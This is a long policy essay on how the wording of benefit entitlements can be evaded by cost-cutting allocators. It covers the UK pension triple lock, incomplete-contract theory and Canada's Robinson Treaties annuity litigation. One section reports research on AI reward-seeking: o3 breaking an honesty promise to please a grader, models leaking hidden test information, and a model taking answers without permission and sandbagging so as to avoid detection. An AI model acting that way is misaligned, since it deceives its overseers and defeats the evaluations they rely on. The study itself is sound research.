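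The triple lock makes the pension grow faster than earnings over time, even if nobody intends it to. The pension follows prices when they rise faster than pay, then follows pay when it catches up. In an extreme case during the pandemic, measured earnings fell by 1.0 percent and then rose by 8.6 percent as workers came back from furlough, a total rise of 7.5 percent over two years. The triple lock would have raised the pension by 2.5 and then 8.6 percent, or 11.3 percent in total.

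The government suspended the earnings link for the second of those increases and paid 3.1 percent instead. Pensions Policy Institute (2021) estimated the saving at £4.9 billion in 2022. Because the law required the pension to rise at least in line with earnings, ministers had to get a bill through Parliament, whereas they had switched benefits from one price index to another without changing the law. The suspension prevented a windfall but went slightly too far, since the pension fell 1.7 percent behind earnings over the two years.

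From 2010 to 2023 the pension rose by 60 percent, while prices rose by 42 percent and earnings by 40 percent. The triple lock now adds about £16 billion a year to a pension bill of £154 billion, according to the research institute IFS (2026). The Intergenerational Foundation's *Unsustainable, unpredictable, and unfair* (2025) reports that the first official forecast put the cost at £5.2 billion a year by 2029–30. Forecasters had not expected prices and pay to be so volatile. Because of that volatility, IFS can estimate only that keeping the rule until 2050 would cost between £5 billion and £40 billion a year in today's terms.

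### The argument over the triple lock

Supporters of the triple lock can point out that for its first decade and more it was restoring value the state pension had lost after 1980. By the National Pensioners Convention's figures, the basic pension was £97.65 a week in 2010 and would have been £161.30 if the earnings link had stayed. Curtice and Clegg (2026), in *What a ratchet!*, reply that this restoration is now complete. The typical pensioner household has as much income as the typical working-age one, and pensioners are half as likely as children to be poor.

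They also deny that the triple lock reduced poverty among pensioners. Pensioners' relative poverty fell by 15.8 percentage points between 1997–98 and 2011–12, mostly because the government introduced a means-tested top-up and raised it with earnings. It has risen by 2.3 points since. These figures cannot settle the argument between Frankfurt and Townsend, because people are in relative poverty when their incomes fall far enough behind the typical household's, whatever they can buy.

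A generous rule for increasing a benefit can also lead governments to save money elsewhere. In *The Future of the Triple Lock*, Torsten Bell (2026), writing as a member of the government, says that previous Conservative governments in effect paid for the triple lock by raising the pension age, which hit people on the lowest incomes hardest. People in poor jobs tend to die younger and have less to live on while they wait, so they lose more from a later pension than they gain from a larger one. Unemployed people also lost out, because their benefits generally follow prices and have grown half as fast as the state pension since the triple lock began.

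In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the triple lock would change in April 2030 and that the savings would help fund a National Care Service (Self, 2026, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*). The pension will still rise every year by inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is higher. It will rise by more only if it would otherwise fall below its 2029–30 value relative to average earnings. The government had not introduced legislation for the change by October 22, according to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to 'adjust' the state pension triple lock?* (2026), but Actuarial Post's *Pensions in the Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the chancellor confirmed the plan in the Budget.

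Suppose prices rise by 6 percent and earnings by 3 percent in one year, then prices by 2 percent and earnings by 5 percent in the next. If earnings and the pension start at 100, earnings reach 108.2, while the present triple lock raises the pension to 111.3 and leaves it permanently ahead of earnings. Under the new rule the pension reaches 108.7, because after the first year's 6 percent increase, the minimum increase is enough to keep it above its target. Bell expects the new rule to save £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion a year by 2050, in the prices of those years.

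The new rule leaves a little upward drift. Curtice and Clegg calculated that a very similar rule, applied since 2012, would have left the pension about 5 percent ahead of earnings in 2030. They prefer to drop the 2.5 percent minimum. Other proposals range from a plain earnings link to a return to prices alone, which the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, suggested in 2025 (MoneyWeek's *Triple lock alternatives*). A return to prices would repeat the decline that began in 1980. The 2030 plan gives pensioners less than the triple lock would, but unlike the price link, it sets a minimum for their position relative to workers.

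### A share of national income

A drafter can go further and define the guarantee as a share of national income. If each person receives 20 percent of average income, the payment grows as fast as the average does. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, treat a basic income this way when they compare proposals for an economy in which AI and robots can do nearly all work. They add that if output were exploding, a fixed percentage of it might better be called a "universal high income".

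The weakness of a share is that it falls when national income does. If average income drops from $50,000 to $45,000, a 20 percent share drops from $10,000 to $9,000, just when more people have lost their jobs and need it. In a famine like the Dutch one, recipients could get their full share and still starve. The text therefore needs a minimum amount as well:

Payment = the larger of (base amount × price index now ÷ index at the base date) and (share × average income now)

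In the recession, a base amount of $10,000 would keep the payment at $10,000 plus any inflation. That is 22 percent of average income, so taxpayers bear more of the loss. Unlike the triple lock, this formula does not let a bad year raise the cost permanently, because it starts from the base amount each time. A drafter could also soften swings by using average income over the last five years, but the payment would then lag behind current incomes. It would be about 4 percent below its proper share if incomes grew 2 percent a year, and 17 percent below if they grew 10 percent.

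When an entitlement is set as a share of earnings, whoever pays it can cut it by switching to a lower measure of earnings. Curtice and Clegg put Britain's new state pension at 35 percent of average earnings but 30 percent of median full-time earnings, because the average includes part-time workers. If a law promised "30 percent of earnings" without defining earnings, the government could switch from the full-time figure to the average and cut the pension by a seventh. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked which measure of earnings the government had assumed for its 2030 rule. The reply, in UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026), mentioned only "average earnings".

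Earnings may also grow more slowly than national income. Trammell and Ho expect that the share of income going to owners of capital could rise greatly if machines take over most work. Suppose national income grows 6.73-fold while wages' share of it halves. Total wages then rise only 3.36-fold, and a pension tied to average pay loses about half its value relative to average income. Linking the pension to national income avoids this, but national income leaves out gains in the value of shares and land, which people can also use to outbid others for a home.

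Sometimes a government has a good reason to change the denominator. Ireland's gross domestic product rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there, but residents did not become a quarter richer. Irish statisticians now publish a modified measure of national income that removes much of this distortion. As with a price index, drafters can give only the statistics office the power to replace the measure.

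Britain's foreign aid target shows what else an allocator can adjust. A 2015 law required the government to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid. When national income fell in 2020, ministers cut £2.9 billion from that year's aid budget, and from 2021 they spent only about 0.5 percent. If the government misses the target, the law only requires a minister to explain why to Parliament. The government also spent 29 percent of the 2022 aid budget on refugees and asylum seekers inside Britain, because international rules let donors count such spending as aid for the first year after arrival. Aid is not an entitlement that a person can claim, but a government could use the same tactics on a law that promised pensioners 5 percent of national income, for instance by counting hospital treatment for older people toward the total. This would be harder if the law set a share for each person and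 required it to be paid in cash.

### Wealth and influence over the guarantee

Falling behind may also make the guarantee less secure, because richer people can spend more on changing it. In the land example, everyone else begins with four times the group's total income. After the growth, they have 17 times as much as the group if the guarantee follows an exact cost-of-living index, and 27 times as much if it stays fixed in money. If both sides spend the same percentage of their income on campaigns and lobbying, the group is outspent by these same ratios, even though its standard of living has not fallen under the exact index.

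Researchers disagree about how far money decides policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with opinion surveys. They concluded in 2014 that, after accounting for the preferences of rich people and organised interests, average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 percent of the time. But these comparisons cover only questions that pollsters asked, and pollsters rarely ask about details such as how a pension rule defines earnings.

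Votes can also make up for a lack of money. British pensioners won the triple lock because there are many of them, they vote, and most younger voters expect to become pensioners too. Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already make large transfers to old, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value, so such support need not collapse when recipients have no economic power. But the unemployed, who are fewer and vote less, got benefits linked only to prices over the same years.

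Frankfurt accepted that the rich may use their advantage to gain improper influence over elections and regulation, and that laws should prevent this. Someone who cares only that people have enough can therefore still object to a guarantee that keeps falling behind other incomes, because its recipients may become too weak politically to defend it. Setting the guarantee as a share of national income would stop it from falling behind, but this is an expensive way to protect recipients' political position. Limiting political spending or giving recipients some control over the capital that pays for the guarantee would address the problem more directly.

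## Can any wording withstand an optimizing allocator?

An index clause, a payment deadline and a minimum number of nurses each remove one way of saving money. An allocator that looks for the cheapest way to comply will then save on something else.

Suppose a benefit has L attributes. For home care these might include hours, punctuality, the carer's skill and the carer's patience. More of any attribute costs more, and each has a lowest possible level, b. The text sets a floor, f, for some attributes and doesn't mention the others. The allocator's problem is to

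minimize cost(x₁, x₂, …, x_L), with x ≥ f for each listed attribute and x ≥ b for each unlisted one

Imagine that the cheapest plan provided more of a listed attribute than its floor requires. The allocator could provide slightly less, break no term and save money, so that plan was not the cheapest after all. The same reasoning rules out any plan that keeps an unlisted attribute above its lowest possible level. The cheapest plan is therefore

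x = f for every listed attribute, and x = b for every unlisted one

If the text guarantees a patient 20 hours of care a week, with carers arriving within 15 minutes of the agreed time, the patient gets exactly 20 hours from carers who arrive 15 minutes late and have the least skill and patience the agency can get away with. A bigger budget does not help, because the agency keeps the extra money. Adding a minimum skill requirement improves the carers' skill but not their patience.

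The derivation assumes that the allocator can adjust each attribute separately, but some attributes are linked. A carer who has to stay for two hours is more likely to notice a bedsore than one who leaves after ten minutes, so a minimum visit length also raises the lowest possible level of attention. A drafter who can list only a few attributes should choose the ones that are hardest to deliver without also delivering the others.

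Few real allocators go as far as the derivation suggests, because many nurses and officials care about the people they serve, and governments worry about scandals and votes. But the derivation shows that financial pressure pushes allocators to erode the entitlement, and that wording alone does little to stop them.

### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result about machines. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources. The person relies on a machine to change the world and gives it a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for all L attributes but covers only some of them. The machine raises its score on the proxy step by step until it gets as close to the maximum as the resources allow.

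Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible level. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the machine has settled while some unlisted attribute is still above its lowest level.
2. Reducing that attribute a little would free some resources.
3. The machine could use those resources to increase a listed attribute, which would raise its score.
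4. The machine had therefore not reached the maximum, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

This does not yet show that the person is worse off, since the gains in listed attributes might be worth more than the losses. The second theorem gives conditions under which they are not. Pick any level of wellbeing, however low. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will sooner or later push the person down to that level if two conditions hold:

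- For every level of wellbeing, the set of affordable states at least that good is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either unaffordable or worse than that level.
- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, a machine can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while the person's wellbeing keeps returning to an acceptable level. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. If each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less wellbeing than the last, and eventually almost none, trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful.

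Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. If the site divides its resources equally, each attribute reaches 5 and the total is 20. If it optimizes only two and the others fall to zero, each of the two reaches 7.07 and the total is 14.1. A proxy that covers n of the four attributes gives a total of 10√n, so one attribute gives 10 and three give 17.3.

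The damage can take a while to appear. Suppose the site starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and wellbeing, and has some resources to spare. The system then raises revenue and engagement quality together:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
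| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the total rises with the score, because the system first uses idle resources and then moves others to where they do more good. Anyone judging the proxy by these early results would have approved of it. In the last step the score rises by only 1 percent, but the total falls by 12 percent.

### Floors instead of goals

These theorems concern objectives, but an entitlement is a constraint. The machine's objective always rewards more of the listed attributes, whereas an allocator has to deliver them only up to a floor and gains nothing by exceeding it.

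In the website example, suppose a law required at least 5 each of revenue and engagement quality. A cost-cutting allocator would deliver only that minimum, for a total of 10, and keep half of the resources. The machine with the incomplete goal reached 14.1 because it put everything it saved into the attributes it was measured by. Unlisted attributes therefore fall to their lowest level under entitlements too, and the recipients may end up with less than the machine would have given them.

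An allocator that has reached the floors and cut everything else to the minimum has no reason to do further damage, so the unlimited loss in the second theorem does not carry over in the same way. How bad the result is depends on the minimum. A boring school lunch still feeds a child, but a resident of an abusive nursing home may be worse off than with no care at all. Floors also protect each listed attribute separately, whereas a machine that maximizes a total may sacrifice one listed attribute for another. When a government adds a target to an entitlement, as England did with hospital waiting times, it also gives managers an objective, so the theorems apply more directly.

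One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the machine hold every unlisted attribute constant. Any increase in its score is then a real improvement, provided the score values the listed attributes as the person does. In the table, the system would stop at the second row, with a total of 19.5. The equivalent in an entitlement is a clause forbidding any reduction from the present standard. But someone has to identify every attribute and measure its present level, and drafters leave attributes out precisely because they can't do this. Holding the unlisted attributes constant also blocks useful changes, such as the small cut in diversity and wellbeing that would raise the total to 20.

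Another remedy is for the person to revise the list regularly, each time listing the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would do the most good. In the example these are always the scarcest ones, so the person would list revenue and engagement quality at the start and change the list once they reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, wastes nothing, and cannot prevent the person from revising the list. Combining both remedies reaches the best possible state. At each revision, the person lists only the attributes for which extra resources would do the most and the least good, and the machine holds the other attributes constant.

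The guarantee depends on the assumption that the machine wastes nothing. Without it, the machine could, in the worst case, sacrifice an enormous amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. Running it for any length of time could then do harm, so the only safe instruction is to stop at once, which also means getting no benefit from it.

A cost-cutting allocator is close to that worst case because it takes the resources it frees out of the service. Regular revision can still shorten the time recipients suffer a particular loss, but it doesn't guarantee that they end up better off, and each revision needs enough votes in the legislature. Stopping at once is rarely possible either, because nursing-home residents need care every day, so a government can safely dismiss a bad provider only if it has another one ready.

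### Why closing loopholes may not be enough

If drafters cannot list everything in advance, they might wait for an allocator to find a loophole and then close it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes why this may fail. If programmers penalize a system's best option, the system may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty. Suppose an AI whose goal is human happiness starts giving people a euphoric drug. If the programmers ban that drug, the AI may switch to another with the same effect.

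Whether repeated bans work depends on how quickly the allocator's remaining options get worse for it. Suppose a welfare agency knows three ways to avoid paying people, which would save it $100 million, $40 million and $10 million a year. Three bans would end the problem. If it has a hundred ways, worth $100 million, $99 million, $98 million and so on, ten bans would still leave it with a way to save $90 million.

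The second pattern is likely when officials can vary a practice by degrees. If a law bans a twenty-page form, they can write a nineteen-page one or split the form in two. A drafter can cover many such variations at once by limiting the result instead of the method, for example by setting a maximum time from application to payment. But this only adds one more attribute to those the law regulates, and the agency can still save on the others.

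Legislative delay and concealment make the problem worse. If legislators need two years to ban a practice and the agency needs two months to replace it, recipients lose money in 24 of every 26 months. Los Angeles County added new obstacles within months of the General Relief settlement. Legislators also tend to ban the practices they notice, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to see.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that a system learn broader prohibitions from examples of narrow ones. A person who sees bans on three euphoric drugs can usually work out the reason for them and would not look for a fourth drug that is still allowed. A law can attempt something similar by banning any practice whose main effect is to deny the benefit to people who qualify. Such a ban covers tactics that nobody foresaw, but its strength depends on the judge who applies it.

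A longer list can even weaken protection for what it omits. Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the prison model, later argued that people may deliberately leave gaps in a contract because a clause about one situation becomes a reference point in disputes about others (described in Klein 2013, *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*). For instance, if a health law guarantees transport to dialysis, an insurer can argue that legislators would have mentioned chemotherapy if they had wanted to include it.

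### AI models that learn what the grader rewards

The derivation assumes that the allocator finds every gap in the text. Human organisations find some of these gaps, and recent experiments suggest that training can make AI systems look for such gaps too.

Companies train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that tries to score well, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

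Højmark and colleagues studied an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

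| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended largely on the grader's apparent preferences. The gap also grew in tests of harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

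The two opposing preferences matter because in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

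They cite similar behaviour in other models. During tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted interim work containing hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

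None of these models was running a benefit programme or had any reason to save money. Højmark and colleagues tested mainly coding tasks, where they expected the effect to be strongest, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The experiments do not show that an AI allocator would cheat claimants, and they provide no evidence about human officials. They do make one assumption of the derivation more plausible, namely that strong optimization against a checklist can produce an agent that prioritizes the checklist over the purpose the checklist was meant to serve.

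An agency that plans to let an AI system decide claims could use the same method. It could lead one copy of the system to believe that auditors check only deadlines and another to believe that they check the quality of decisions, then give both the same claims. A large difference between their decisions would suggest that the system adjusts its decisions to what it believes is audited. Just telling the system what the auditors check would be less reliable, because some models recognised such statements as a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted.

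### Enforcing what nobody can describe

Economic theory also offers a serious argument that wording can do more than this implies. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to write a contract that works as well as if they could. They need to foresee only how much they might gain or lose, and how likely each outcome is. They can fill in the physical details later, provided the contract gives both sides a reason to tell the truth about them.

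The plainest version of the mechanism is in Maskin (2002), *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*. Suppose a seller agrees to develop a new kind of machine for a buyer. Once it exists, both will know what it is worth to the buyer, but a court will not. The contract makes the price rise with the value that the buyer reports. This rewards the seller for making a better machine, but it also tempts the buyer to report too low a value. The contract therefore lets the seller challenge the report:

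1. The buyer reports that the machine is worth 60.
2. If the seller challenges this, the buyer pays the seller a fine of 50 and must choose between buying the machine for 80 and walking away.
3. If the buyer chooses to buy, the machine must be worth at least 80 to them, so the report was false. The sale goes ahead and the seller keeps the fine.
4. If the buyer walks away, the challenge has failed, and the seller pays a fine of 100 to a third party.

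If the machine is really worth 100, the buyer gains 20 by buying it for 80, so the challenge succeeds. If it is worth 60, the buyer would lose 20, so the buyer refuses and the seller loses 50 overall on the fines. The seller will therefore challenge only false reports, and a buyer who knows this will tell the truth. A similar procedure tests the seller's reports about costs. When everyone behaves as expected, nobody pays a fine, and the contract rewards quality without having to describe it.

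Even on its own terms, the theorem removes the problem of description but not the problem of hidden effort. If luck also affects how good the machine is, a poor result does not prove that the seller was lazy. Maskin and Tirole give an example in which a product comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red otherwise. A contract that mentions the colours in advance can pay for blue. If nobody foresaw them, the failure to describe them does matter, because nobody cares about the colour and so asking people how much they value the product will not reveal it.

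The main reply is that the buyer and seller can renegotiate. Suppose the machine is worth 100 and the seller has rightly challenged the buyer's report of 60. If the buyer walks away, the seller owes 100 to a third party. The buyer and seller could both gain by cancelling that payment and taking 50 each. The buyer would then get 50 by walking away and only 20 by buying, so the buyer walks away and the valid challenge fails. A seller who expects this will not challenge, so the buyer can lie without penalty.

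Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, and the economist Ilya Segal (1999) built models in which this problem is severe. The seller could make any of a very large number of goods, only one of which will turn out to be the right one, and the two sides can always renegotiate. As the number of possible goods grows, even the best contract becomes no better than having no contract and bargaining afterwards.

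Maskin replied that the fine can be a gamble. A seller whose challenge fails has an even chance of paying the buyer a large sum or receiving the same sum from the buyer. The buyer gains nothing on average, so the buyer has no reason to make a valid challenge fail, but a seller who dislikes risk will avoid making a false one. A computer could settle the gamble the moment the buyer chooses, leaving no time to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole also suggest a clause that lets either side collect a large penalty by revealing a secret second contract.

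These repairs are logically sound but would work badly in a benefit program. A patient who disputed the quality of nursing care would have to risk a ruinous sum on a coin toss. The mechanism also works only if both sides know how good the service is, and many recipients do not. Recipients who urgently need money may accept a poor settlement instead of pursuing a good claim. Maskin and Tirole did not intend their mechanisms for practical use. They wanted to find out what perfectly rational people could achieve, and concluded that economists need a better theory of people who are not perfectly rational.

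One part of the mechanism is still useful to a drafter, because people's choices can reveal quality that nobody can describe. Suppose a home-care service costs $2,000 a month per person, and the text lets anyone take $1,200 in cash instead. If most people choose the cash, that is good evidence that the service is worth much less than it costs, although some may take it because they are behind on the rent. The allocator must not keep the $800 difference, since it would then profit from making the service so bad that people leave.

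### When wording is enough

Hart and Moore's *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004) treats a contract as a list of possible outcomes. The parties rule out every outcome that is not on the list and bargain later over those that are. An entitlement can work the same way, but its recipients usually have little bargaining power, so the text has to rule out every outcome they could not tolerate. The text can do this on its own only under certain conditions.

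A benefit is easiest to protect by drafting when it has few attributes and all of them are verifiable, because once the text lists them all, an allocator that does the minimum still delivers the whole benefit. A cash pension consists of an amount, an index, a payment date, an eligibility test and a source of money. A vaccination programme comes close, because a court can check whether a person received an approved dose on time. Even these short lists are easy to get wrong. Alaska's dividend formula, for example, turned out not to authorise any payment.

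A benefit with more attributes is manageable if the ones the text leaves out cannot fall to an intolerable level. Other laws may prevent this, as food-safety rules do for school lunches. The recipient's freedom to leave may also prevent it, if there is somewhere better to go and the allocator loses money when people leave. The drafter should judge such a benefit by imagining every unlisted attribute at its worst. If the result is disappointing but bearable, the text may not need to mention those attributes.

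The wording might still hold if the allocator gains nothing by lowering an attribute the text doesn't list. The derivation at the start depends on every attribute costing something. But a clear letter costs no more to post than a confusing one, so an agency has little reason to confuse people unless confusion stops them from claiming. Where quality does cost money, the text can require the allocator to spend a fixed budget on recipients and give them anything left over. The allocator then can't profit from harmful savings, but it also has no financial reason to find harmless ones, and staff can still lower quality to save themselves effort.

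A for-profit nursing home with a fixed fee per resident meets none of these conditions. Much of what matters to residents is hard to prove in court, the worst possible care can kill them, and the owner keeps whatever the home doesn't spend. A longer list of duties would help with the failings it covers, but for the rest, residents need someone with the power to step in even when the home has technically met every duty.

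## Who decides what the text leaves open: standards, courts and control

A drafter can give a judge the power to fill gaps in a text by promising "adequate" care and letting the judge decide what is adequate. Recipients can also hold some of this power, for instance by owning part of whatever pays for the benefit. If the text doesn't assign this power, it usually stays with whoever allocates the benefit.

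### Rules, standards and residual control

A rule fixes in advance what the allocator owes, such as $1,000 on the first of each month. A standard, such as "a decent income", leaves a judge to fill in the amount later. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that a rule costs more to write, because someone has to do the research beforehand, but less to apply. If a rule costs $1 million to write and $10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $500 to apply, the rule is cheaper once there are more than about 1,840 cases. A pension paid to millions of people therefore needs a rule, while a standard suits questions that are rare and varied, such as whether a nurse ignored a resident's pain.

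A duty to keep applications "reasonably simple" can also apply to an agency that splits a banned form in two to get around the ban. But under a standard, recipients do not know what they are owed until a judge has ruled, and few can afford to go to court.

The idea of residual control comes from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which defines owning an asset as having the right to decide whatever contracts leave open about its use. If two firms leave something out of their contract, they will bargain over it later, and the owner will be in a stronger position because it can use the asset even if the talks fail. Grossman and Hart were mainly interested in how this affects effort. For example, an insurance agent who owns the client list can take the clients to another company, so the agent has good reason to look for loyal ones.

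Residual control also affects who gets the money. Suppose a community hunts on land where a mine would earn 100 a year but destroy the hunting, which is worth 10 a year. If the community can refuse the mine, the government has to bargain. Agreement would bring a gain of 90, and splitting it equally would leave the community with 55 and the government with 45. If the government can open the mine alone, it receives the full 100 and decides how much, if anything, to pay the community. A promise to share the profits fairly would help the community only if someone other than the government could decide what is fair.

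Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this branch of economics to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compared a machine's specified goal to a contract that omits most of what the machine's designers want. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round it, knowing that an employer, a court or the neighbours would expect this.

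People who sign an incomplete contract can plan to complete it by renegotiating once they know more, or by having a third party, such as a court, supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss both methods, which can also apply to entitlements. But if renegotiation fails, the old terms usually continue, which suits an allocator whose costs are falling. Adjudication helps recipients if they can reach a judge who is independent and willing to set an amount. Two Canadian treaties have tested both methods over 175 years.

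### An annuity that was supposed to grow

In the Robinson Treaties of 1850, the Anishinaabe of Lake Huron and Lake Superior gave up vast territories to the Crown (the state). They kept reserves and the right to hunt and fish, and the Crown promised to pay them every year forever. The payment was at first about $1.70 a person under the Huron treaty and $1.60 under the Superior treaty, according to the Supreme Court of Canada in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

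Unlike other treaties, which fixed the annuity, these two said it "shall be augmented from time to time" if the land produced enough for the government to pay more without loss (quoted in *Restoule*, a legal commentary by Bankes, 2024). Nobody was to receive more than £1 (about $4) a year, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased ...". The Crown raised the annuity to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again.

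The drafters had therefore foreseen that the right amount would change. But they set no date for a review and no formula for the increase. The government that owed the money also collected the revenue from the land and decided whether it could afford to pay more. It behaved like the cost-cutting allocator that delivers only the minimum level of each listed attribute.

For a long time, nobody outside the government could correct this. Canada and Ontario went to court over the annuities in the 1890s, but only to settle which of them had to pay. From 1927 to 1951, federal law made it an offence to raise money from First Nations people for a legal claim without the government's consent.

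The Lake Superior First Nations sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron First Nations in 2014. Chief Duncan Michano told the trial court that he grew up without electricity or running water, a short walk from a town with running water and its own power plant. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Canada and Ontario both admitted they had long been in breach of the treaties, but they still disagreed with the First Nations about what the clause required.

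### What the Supreme Court read into the clause

On the narrowest reading, the Crown owed no more than $4 and could decide as it pleased whether to pay more. The trial judge preferred a more generous reading, in which the $4 limit applied only to the money each individual received, and the Crown also had to share its net revenue from the land fairly with the community.

In July 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously chose a reading between the two. Under this reading, the clause is a rule up to $4, since the Crown must raise the annuity to that amount when the land produces enough. Above $4 the clause is a standard. The Crown must decide from time to time whether to pay more, and how much, and it must use this discretion honourably, liberally and justly. Courts can review the result.

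Ontario had argued that the Crown only had to consider an increase. That duty would have protected nobody, because a government could meet it by considering an increase every year and refusing it. The court held that the Crown's obligation covers the substance of the decision as well as the procedure. It also called unlimited discretion "a legal impossibility" in Canada. Bankes points out that the precedents for this came from public law, which limits what governments may do. In a legal system that allowed unlimited discretion, the same words might have given the Anishinaabe nothing above $4.

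The First Nations lost on two other points. The court held that the treaties did not promise a fair share of the revenue, so judges had no percentage to calculate. It also held that the Crown was not a fiduciary, someone who must act solely in another person's interest. The treaties recorded the Crown's wish to deal justly with "all Her subjects", so it may weigh the needs of other Canadians against those of the Anishinaabe. A drafter who wants undivided loyalty has to write that duty into the text.

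### How the Crown set the amount

Canada and Ontario had settled the Huron group's claim for past underpayment in 2023, for $10 billion. The Supreme Court gave the Crown six months to negotiate with the Superior group. If the talks failed, the Crown would set the compensation itself and explain its reasons, and a court could review the amount and the process.

This was a cautious remedy for a debtor that, in the court's words, had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". The court chose it because the treaties promised an honest decision about increases, not a particular sum, and because judges have little expertise in weighing one group's needs against everyone else's. The court also thought an agreement would do more than a judgment to repair the relationship.

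The sums under discussion were far apart. SooToday's *Supreme Court allows part of Ontario's appeal in treaty annuities case* reports that the Superior group had earlier asked for more than $126 billion in damages. The later figures come from *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), in which the Ontario Superior Court of Justice reviewed the Crown's decision and put the Superior population at 16,259.

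| Amount for the Superior group | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Damages it had earlier claimed | $126 billion | $7.7 million |
| First offers from Canada and Ontario, December 2024 | $3 billion | $185,000 |
| Its counteroffer, January 7, 2025 | $35.7 billion | $2.2 million |
| Amount the Crown set, January 27, 2025 | $3.6 billion | $221,000 |
| For comparison: the Huron settlement | $10 billion | about $228,000 |

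Both governments said they had set the $3.6 billion by considering five factors that the Supreme Court had listed: the seriousness of the breach, the number and needs of the Superior Anishinaabe, the Crown's earnings from the land, the needs of other people, and what the Crown's honour required. Only the earnings came with figures, and economists had argued over those for months at trial.

On February 27, 2026, Justice Patricia Hennessy upheld the amount as falling within the "range of honourable results", despite serious criticism of the Crown's conduct. Its negotiators could not make commitments because, the Crown said, this would restrict the ministers' discretion. She called that explanation "not rational". The negotiators also refused for months to say whether the Huron settlement mattered. The First Nations had argued that it should not, and that any comparison of the groups should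 be based on how far the money would close the gap in incomes. On that basis, they put the equivalent of the Huron settlement at $6.06 billion.

The Crown's decision relied heavily on the Huron settlement. The Superior group has about 37 percent as many people as the Huron group and received about 36 percent as much money. Hennessy found this "an implausible coincidence" unless equal payment per person had been the ceiling from the start. But she held that a government may consider how its treatment of one treaty partner affects another. She judged the Crown's reasons as a whole and gave the Crown the deference that the Supreme Court had called for.

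The First Nations gained a great deal by going to court. Compensation of $221,000 a person equals more than 55,000 annual payments of $4. But the review itself added little. A judge who asks only whether an amount is acceptable does not have to choose between $3.6 billion and ten times that, and a debtor that expects this can aim for the lowest acceptable amount.

Six of the twelve Superior First Nations have received their money, according to Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The other six, including Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg, say they never gave up title to their land. Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg's 7.38 percent share, about $266 million, earns interest until the First Nation settles its title claim. Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg (2026) told members in a March 10 letter that lawyers and community leaders would review the ruling and discuss it with the other First Nations.

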